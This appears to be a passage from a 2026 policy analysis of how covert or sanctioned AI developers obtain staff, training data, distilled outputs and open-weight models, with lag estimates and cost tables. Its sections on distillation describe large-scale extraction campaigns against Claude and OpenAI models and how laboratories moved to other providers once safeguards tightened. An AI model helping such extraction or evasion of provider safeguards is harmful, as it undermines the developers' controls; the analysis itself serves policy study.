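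Both changes hurt a frontier laboratory less than they hurt anyone else. At Anthropic's average staff costs, $100,000 covers about one month of one employee. For a university hiring a researcher on $70,000 a year, it is well over a year's salary. The larger risk to the laboratories is a loss of Chinese students, since many of their Chinese researchers first came to the United States as students. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Trump later said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A policy that kept them out would take years to affect the laboratories, but it would shrink the American lead even if the rules on AI did not change.

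China has tried both to attract technical talent and to keep it. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Other reports that March said DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. Such restrictions protect trade secrets and make it harder for foreign rivals to hire staff away, but they also cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues, and may discourage Chinese scientists in the United States from returning. Approval from its home government therefore helps a developer get staff, but that government can also restrict where they travel.

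### Do researchers prefer lawful employers?

One argument that compliant developers have an advantage is that talented people don't want to work for developers operating outside the law. Nobody has tested this directly, because every known frontier developer has the approval of its own state. Studies of where researchers work can test only the weaker claim that researchers avoid employers the United States has penalised, and the evidence from China is against that claim. An engineer in Beijing faces no legal risk from working for a company on the US Entity List, and the job still comes with a contract, a salary and the chance to publish.

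Supplier approval may still affect hiring indirectly, because researchers want chips for their experiments and a laboratory with little compute can give each of them fewer, however well it pays. This is a good reason to expect some of the best people to choose American employers, but the studies can't separate the effect of compute from that of higher pay, better universities or a family already settled in the United States.

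Some researchers care about more than legality. Anthropic warned investors that many of its employees had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. People like that would be hard to recruit for a project that broke a treaty or a domestic ban. But a government running such a project could call it national service, and its staff would not be breaking any law their own state enforced.

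A private group would find hiring much harder. It couldn't advertise, sponsor visas, let its researchers publish, or pay them in shares they could sell. A capable team need not be very large. DeepSeek's five papers had a little over 200 authors, while Anthropic has 5,300 employees. A state could plausibly hide 200 people, but a private group would run the risk that any one of them might inform on it.

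## Training data and distillation

Unlike chips and staff, data can be copied. Frontier developers train on text and code from the public web, archives they buy or license, records of how people use their products, and answers written by other models. Legal standing matters most for other models' answers, because a few companies own the best models and can decide who uses them.

### The web, archives and users

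Barred and covert developers have the same access to the public web as licensed ones. Developers of open-weight models, most of them now Chinese, do not seem short of text. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the training data these models use per active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given word) has roughly tripled each year since 2022. By 2025 the ratio was 20 times what Chinchilla, a well-known 2022 study, suggested was optimal. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on China, says that Chinese laboratories have "plenty of data".

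Purchased archives and user records favour developers with money and customers, which gives the American leaders an edge, though it may not be large. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, points out that the top three American laboratories have far more research compute, bought data and user data than the makers of open models, yet their lead has stayed at about six months. Lambert, who helps to build open models, calls the benefits of these resources "relatively fine margins". This inference from the size of the lead can't separate the effect of data from that of compute.

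Lambert expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in coding. GitHub holds a huge stock of public code, and programs can be tested automatically, so a model can practise without licensed data. Lacking user records would hurt a covert developer more than a barred one, because a covert developer has no public product to collect them from.

### Paying for books afterwards

Anthropic had both kinds of approval but did not get all its text lawfully. It downloaded pirated collections containing millions of books, and authors sued. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have legally bought, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), but his ruling did not excuse the pirated copies. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025.

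The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed books, or about $3,000 each. By April 2026 authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 per cent of the list, which includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office. In return, the owners give up claims over Anthropic's past copying of those books. They keep any claims about what its models write, and about anything it has done since 25 August 2025.

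The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 a book, or $72 billion for the whole list, which is more than seven times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. The settlement exceeded the $1.4 billion that Anthropic earned in the quarter when it signed. A year later, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic earned the amount of the settlement in about eight days. It had until September 2027 to finish paying, in four instalments, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

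Buying and scanning the books lawfully would have been much cheaper than the settlement. At $30 a copy, every book on the list would have cost about $14 million, or 1 per cent of the settlement, before scanning. Piracy presumably saved Anthropic time more than money.

The settlement reduced Anthropic's lead only slightly. The $1.5 billion was about 22 per cent of its compute spending in 2025. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, 22 per cent more compute equals just under a month of growth. The bill could still rise, because 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits. Several appeals are also pending, though two concern only lawyers' fees.

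### Whether China has looser limits

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that China can partly make up for its chip shortage through easier access to data, free of some legal constraints such as copyright law. They make the point in passing, without an example.

On paper, Chinese law does not exempt AI developers from copyright. The government's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawfully sourced training data and to respect intellectual property. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service had produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. But that case was about a model's output, and one small award is weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat training on half a million pirated books. Zelikow and colleagues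 may be right about enforcement, but laboratories in both countries keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't check who uses more pirated text.

Even if they are right, the advantage is small. An American laboratory can buy the same books that a Chinese one pirates, so looser enforcement saves the Chinese laboratory money but doesn't give it better data. Anthropic's case suggests the saving is worth less than a month.

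Access to some data does depend on the home government's approval. Zelikow and colleagues note that governments hold many kinds of data and restrict much of it to approved uses. A government could open this data to a favoured laboratory, or to a covert project of its own.

### What a weaker model learns from a stronger one

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In distillation proper, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". If p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and q(w) is the student's, training reduces the sum over all words of

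p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)),

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. A company using a rival's model usually sees only the finished text. It therefore trains the student to give a high probability to the words the teacher actually wrote, which reduces −log q(w) for those words alone. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" is not an accurate name for this, but most people use it.

A teacher model can give a student model more than answers to train on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories using Claude models to write step-by-step reasoning and to grade answers against a checklist. A developer can also have a strong model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for the student.

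Distillation saves compute because the student model trains only on the results of the teacher's long and expensive training. Each of the teacher's answers can also be used many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

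DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
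| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost less than 5 points on MATH but 22 on GPQA, so a small student can score almost as well as its teacher on one test and much worse on another. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.

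### Why distillation does not put a follower ahead

A student model learns from what its teacher can already do, so distillation by itself mainly helps a follower catch up. Epoch AI thinks developers with less compute could pass the leaders only with better algorithms or data of their own, and it expects the leaders to find most of those improvements first because experiments also need compute. Catching up can still make it easier to overtake later, since a follower that is close behind needs a smaller breakthrough.

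Developers that rely on distillation also have to keep returning to the leaders' newest models. Pirated books stay useful for years, but a model's answers become less useful as training data when better models are released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The leaders can exploit this dependence by keeping their best models to themselves or limiting them to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

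Distillation may also become less useful as training methods change. Lambert thinks it explains much of how open models keep up but matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored. A follower still has to build the environments in which the model practices and pay for the compute to run them.

### How much distillation the laboratories report

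Anthropic has published the only detailed counts of distillation exchanges. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot alone. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges might have yielded 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 7,700 per exchange. Multiplying the other laboratories' exchange counts by that average gives a rough idea of how much text each could have collected.

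| Laboratory | Reported in | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | Over 23 million | 180 billion |

Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have collected far more than they needed for a large effect, and Lambert wrote that MiniMax's amount could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's exchanges would have supplied about a quarter of the tokens needed to distil R1. They may have helped with particular skills but can't explain DeepSeek's success.

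OpenAI has made similar accusations without publishing a comparable count. In February, it told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested answers from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. It later said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Both American companies are accusing competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind the claims. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with corroboration from other companies.

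### How much of the lag it removes

Epoch AI independently estimates, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training included other improvements, so distillation accounts for only some of that saving.

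By the rule that converts compute gaps into months, a tenfold gap means a lag of about ten months. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, the lag falls to five months, and if to a fifth, three months. A threefold reduction would explain most of why Chinese models trail by less than expected from their compute budgets. That doesn't prove distillation is the cause, because better engineering or underestimated compute would have the same effect.

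By the same rule, a threefold saving shortens any developer's lag by five months. A covert project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would trail by about 15 months instead of 20, provided it could still use the leaders' latest models and had enough compute to train a large student.

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have talent but too little compute, and keep up by evading the chip controls and, in large part, by distilling American models. If governments stopped both, it says, the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute, but under the rule that ratio gives a lag of only 11 months. Anthropic's higher figure depends on its argument that a compute lead compounds, because leaders run more experiments and can use their own models to speed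 up research. That may be right, but Anthropic also stands to gain from the policies it recommends.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also treats distillation as only one of the ways followers copy a leader's advances.

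Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use on their own models, so the dispute is about distilling other developers' models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from training competing models on answers from the companies' own models, but AsiaOne describes the practice as legal.

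These terms can put compliant developers at a disadvantage. A French or American follower that obeys them gives up a saving that a Chinese rival may take, and it would be easier to sue than that rival if it broke them.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reports. Another source said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy.

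If the reports are accurate, they are the most direct evidence that losing access to American models holds Chinese developers back. But all of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, and the articles rely on the same few reports. A laboratory running late may also prefer to blame its rivals. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime. Training a model that much larger can easily take longer than planned.

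The new limits on renting chips abroad probably don't explain the missed date, because a model due in November should have been nearly finished when they took effect. Before the limits, Z.ai hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The limits could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. By this account, safeguards and all other earlier causes together delayed Z.ai by a month or two, and the limits may add several more months.

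A month or two is much less than the five months that a threefold saving would be worth, perhaps because the safeguards have stopped only some of the distillation. The next releases may help to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot trains its models on chips rented abroad. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 slips much further than Z.ai's GLM-5.5, the chip rule is the likelier reason. Similar delays would point towards the safeguards. Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models also suggests that any one company has a limited ability to prevent distillation, since a follower needs only one strong model that it can still copy.

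## What open-weight models give to developers without legal access

Distillation works only while a follower has access to the stronger model. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account, and its developer cannot take it back. Most leading open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories, so a covert developer anywhere can also use what those laboratories achieve with limited chips.

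### What a download transfers

Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The weights are free to download and take up 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Moonshot also published a technical report on its training method and three pieces of software it had used in training, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, which lists no training data among the releases.

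Whoever downloads K3 gets a trained model without paying for the chips, failed experiments or staff behind it. 快刀青衣 (2026) explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that they can train it further on their own examples, compress it or build a new model from it, but can't read the weights like source code. The licence lets most companies use K3 freely and sets extra terms for large businesses that sell it as a service, though a covert developer would ignore those terms.

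Open-weight models are also better teachers for distillation than closed models. A company distilling Claude sees only the text Claude outputs, while a company with its own copy of K3 can see the probability K3 assigns to every possible next token. No provider can track how many queries that company runs or cut off its access.

A covert developer could also use the model in place of staff. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that, late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. A project that must limit who knows about it gains more from such help than an ordinary company does.

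The download doesn't include the means to build a successor, and the copy falls further behind until somebody publishes a better model.

### How far open models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how long open models took to match the best score on its capabilities index, and counted a match when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored one point less. At times there was no lag. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

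In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must outscore the older leading model.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by eight points on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

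Measuring the lag on individual benchmarks gives a wider range. The method uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and sets score thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such measurements, running up to spring 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

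The difference most likely arises because developers of open models tune them to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But some of the private gap may not reflect a real difference in ability. People who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private test, FrontierMath, which may have let its models pass the marks early. Still, the private figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because developers haven't seen those tasks in advance either.

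| Who measured, or how | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and best overall models, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Timed marks, spring 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Timed marks, spring 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | Open models and the closed models that began the agentic era | 4.8 and 6 |

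These measurements show different trends. The timed marks show that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1, and has grown since. SemiAnalysis finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and about five or six months to match the first strong agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

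Both can be right, because SemiAnalysis measures how long it takes to match the model that opened an era, and by then the leading developers have released newer models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 four days earlier. The timed marks matter more to a developer hoping to reach the frontier, while the time until an open model first has a particular skill matters more to an attacker who needs that skill.

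Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between open and closed models to about five months on Epoch AI's index in July 2026. It outscored Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, but the firm's analysts preferred Fable for daily work. Moonshot AI, which developed K3, ranks it behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American laboratories have since released stronger models, so the gap was probably wider by late 2026, unless newer open models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.4 have offset those gains.

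### What it costs to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights need

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes,

of fast memory. Working space brings this to about 1.5 terabytes for a single user. K3 activates only about 104 billion parameters for each word, but all of them have to be in memory because the choice changes from word to word.

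Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, calculates that the smallest practical set-up for running the model is eight recent AMD or Nvidia chips. Dugan works for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out such chips. Eight AMD chips at $4.76 an hour each cost about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses them. They can serve at least 40 requests at once.

For a small user, buying access from Moonshot is much cheaper than renting chips to run the model. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so even a very heavy user who goes through 50 million a month pays at most $750. Renting eight chips becomes cheaper at about 40 such users. An organisation with fewer users would run its own copy for privacy or control, or to hide what it was doing.

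Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which 快刀青衣 prices at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million. The chips draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver but very little for a data centre. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a smaller open model with about 753 billion parameters, runs on eight Nvidia H200s, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. A server with eight H200s costs 1.88 million yuan in China, or about $280,000.

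Moonshot has not published the cost of training K3, so any estimate has to start from earlier models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it converts FLOP into cost by multiplying the chip-hours needed by the hourly rent. An H100 at 35 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so K2.5 took roughly 4.7 million chip-hours. At $2.25 an hour, that compute would cost about $10 million.

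K3 has about three times as many parameters as K2.5. If it took three times the compute, its final run cost about $30 million and would have occupied 6,500 H100s for 90 days. The final run is also the smaller part of the total cost. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, made that point about an earlier model when he said its reported cost of $4.6 million was not official (Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). If the final run made up roughly 10 to 23 per cent of K3's compute spending, as Denain and Wu found elsewhere, the total was $130 million to $300 million.

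| Way of getting K3's abilities | Chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access, one heavy user | None | Up to $750 a month |
| Rent the smallest practical set-up | 8 | $334,000 a year |
| Buy the set-up Moonshot recommends | 64 | $2.5 million |
| Repeat the final training run | 6,500 H100s for 90 days | $30 million |
| Repeat the whole research effort | Not known | $130 million to $300 million |

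Renting eight chips for a year therefore costs about a ninetieth as much as the final training run. The chips are also easy to get, since one ordinary black-market order of 200 or 300 could run several copies of K3. Sixty-four B300s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3.5 million, less than a third of the level at which a data centre renting to Chinese companies needs a US licence.

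Large cloud companies can serve K3 to many customers at a lower cost than a small group can, because a small group pays higher rents and can't keep its chips busy. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) measured how fast different chips run K3 on agentic coding. A B300 handled 6,083 tokens a second, or 22 million an hour. Large cloud companies that own their B300s pay about $2.26 an hour for each, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, so a million tokens cost them about 10 cents. This is far below Moonshot's prices, partly because that figure includes input tokens, which are much cheaper to process than output tokens.

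Fine-tuning K3 is harder than running it. It requires more precision than 4 bits, and at 16 bits the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, write that their company, whose business is training models, had to rebuild parts of its system to fine-tune K3 efficiently. A small group without specialists would mostly have to use the model as released.

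### How much lag a download removes

By the rule that converts compute into time, a covert group training its own model would trail the leader by about 31 months if it had 2,000 smuggled chips, or by about 19 months if it spent $1 billion a year on rented chips. Either group could instead download a model that trails the leader by 4 to 10 months. Open weights therefore shorten such a group's lag by 9 to 27 months, more than any other way of getting around the lack of legal access.

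Open-weight models are worth much less to a developer without legal access, which trails by only five to eight months and often built the open model itself. For a fully licensed leader, they are mostly competing products.

Open weights don't take a developer's general capabilities beyond those of the published model. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of the compute assumed here for K3's final run. That is enough for a lot of specialised training on top of K3, perhaps enough to make it dangerous in one field, but not enough to train the next general model.

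### Attackers and defenders

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). It found that attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

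Some attackers used resold access to reach models whose weights the developers had not released, so keeping weights closed would make attacks more expensive without preventing them. Closed weights still let a developer find and close stolen accounts, but it can't do anything about a downloaded copy of an open model.

Open-weight models benefit lawful users too. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested how well models could do a defender's task of finding a report relevant to a described threat and explaining why it mattered. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96 out of 1, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 0.93, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 0.90 and K3 0.86. Small differences between these scores mean little, because a panel of judges graded the answers and, on 18 of the 50 tasks, two AI models could not agree on any report that described the threat. Qwen3.8-27B has about a hundredth of K3's parameters and at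 4 bits would need only about 14 gigabytes of memory, which a single consumer graphics card can provide. A hospital could run it without sending its records to anyone.

Open-weight models help developers whom OpenAI and Anthropic would refuse more than they help lawful defenders. Without open models, a lawful defender could pay for a closed one, which would probably be better, while a developer who had been refused would have to steal access or go without.

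### The dispute of July 2026

K3's release made open weights a political question in Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was weighing measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights too early. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that the letter had 25 signatories at first and 133 four days later, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business.

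The signatories argued that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and make safeguards easier to develop. They also argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that he had never wanted a ban. He wrote that a rule against American companies using Chinese models would not make attacks any harder, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." It would deprive law-abiding users of a cheap tool that others could still use. Amodei agreed that open models help competition and customers, but not that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years.

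The November findings fit the signatories' view of cybersecurity better than Amodei's, since the centre judged that ordinary defences could have stopped most of the attacks. The findings don't cover biology, where no defence is as quick as installing a software update.

Amodei's argument about bad actors is strong against a ban on using open models, but it doesn't apply to measures aimed at the laboratories that publish them. He proposes three such measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, deterring industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed. The first two would delay the next open model for covert and lawful users alike. Amodei concedes that the third would work only if China took part, which he thinks it might do to prevent biological weapons.

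Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the positions they take. Nvidia sells more chips when thousands of organisations run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. That is no reason to dismiss either argument, but claims about who gains from open weights need evidence from someone with less at stake.

### Will Chinese laboratories keep publishing?

A covert developer that uses open-weight models depends on other companies' decisions to give away models that are expensive to train, and companies have changed their minds before. Meta led open-weight development in 2024 with its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba also sold Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, while publishing the weights of smaller models.

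Other releases suggest the opposite. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to 字母榜, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 19 July and promised to publish its weights. Moonshot's K3 was the largest open model at its release.

A chip shortage gives these companies a reason to publish their weights. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it lacked compute, Yicai reported. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot couldn't. 张 counts six foreign platforms that supported K3 on the day of its release, and Huawei adapted the model to run on its Ascend chips.

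The cost of keeping up with closed models gives open-weight developers a reason to stop releasing their weights. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3's technical report argues that open models will fall further behind closed ones if they stay at about a trillion parameters. Bigger models cost more, and a company that gives them away has to earn the money back. Moonshot has already raised its prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheap substitute, whereas DeepSeek had priced R1 as one. Z.ai now has shareholders who expect profits, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have new investors.

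So far Chinese laboratories have mostly kept publishing their best models, sometimes after a delay or with tighter terms. A full switch to closed releases would matter a great deal, because few other developers could replace them. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on one index, while the next-best open model, also Chinese, scored 51.1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, and its closed GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150. At the usual rate of progress, that gap is about eight months, and gpt-oss-120b would have aged another 16 months by December 2026.

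## Sanctioned states and covert projects

A sanctioned state can fund its own laboratories and download the same open-weight models as anyone else, but it can't openly buy the chips to train its own. Russia publishes enough about its models to allow a rough estimate of how much this holds them back. Iran publishes little and North Korea almost nothing.

### Russia

Sber (also called Sberbank), a state-controlled bank, builds the best-documented Russian models. Its GigaChat 4, released on 26 November 2026, has 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each word. The weights are free to download under the MIT licence, but Sber is under US blocking sanctions, so Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, advises Americans to check the rules first. Sber says the model can work for several hours without help, planning a task, acting and correcting its own mistakes, according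 to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026).

Sber also says it trains its models from scratch instead of starting from foreign weights. Outsiders can test this because Sber publishes base models and checkpoints saved during training. GigaChat 4's design draws more on Chinese work. A quarter of its layers use a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed to relate the words of a long text to one another. Yandex, Russia's main search company, borrowed more. It said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

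Sber's previous flagship came out in July 2026 and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3.2, then seven months old. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's published description of the model, gives it an average of 60.1 on 15 tests, against 61.0 for V3.2. GigaChat led by 1.7 points on the six tests in Russian and trailed by 2.6 on the other nine. Its worst result was on Terminal-Bench 2, where models work at a computer's command line, with a score of 13.5 against 29.2 for V3.2.

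Sber's managers describe a similar gap. Its chief executive, German Gref, said in September that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he expected the gap to persist (Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей*, 2026). Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI work, agreed in an interview for Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей* (2026) and put the lag behind the best American models at about 12 months. That is consistent with Chinese models trailing American ones by five to eight months.

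GigaChat 4's own scores suggest that the gap may be wider. It scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, but only 35.4 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74.3 per cent on DeepSWE. Faisal points out that Sber did not compare GigaChat 4 with Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8, the strongest open models.

### What Russia has to train with

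Gref and Frolov both blame a shortage of computing capacity. Gref said the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, and he described Chinese companies as not limited in capacity, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). Moonshot and Z.ai would dispute that description, but they have much more capacity than Sber.

Russia makes no advanced chips, and it trains its models on supercomputers that date from before the war in Ukraine and use older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so nobody has a reliable total.

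The cost of Sber's new model gives a rough estimate of the lag. Experts put it at 4 billion to 6 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель* (2026), or about $47 million to $71 million at September's exchange rate. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in 10 to 16 hours. At $2.25 an hour each, it would rent 2,400 to 3,600 H100e for a year. Anthropic's working figure of 2 million H100e is 550 to 830 times larger. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that implies a lag of 28 to 30 months, more than twice Frolov's estimate.

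Sber's total compute must be larger than the budget for one model, which explains some of the difference. Sber also follows methods that DeepSeek and others have published, and Frolov said that being behind lets his team spend far less. The rest of the difference may be optimism, since DeepSWE is a harder test than most of those on which GigaChat does well.

Old chips are enough to train a model of this size. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. If GigaChat 4's final run took as many hours per active parameter, it needed about 3.1 million, which 1,430 H100s could supply in 90 days. About 4,600 A100s, the previous generation, could do the same by ChinaTalk's conversion rate. The chip shortage matters more for the work around the final run, especially the experiments Gref mentioned.

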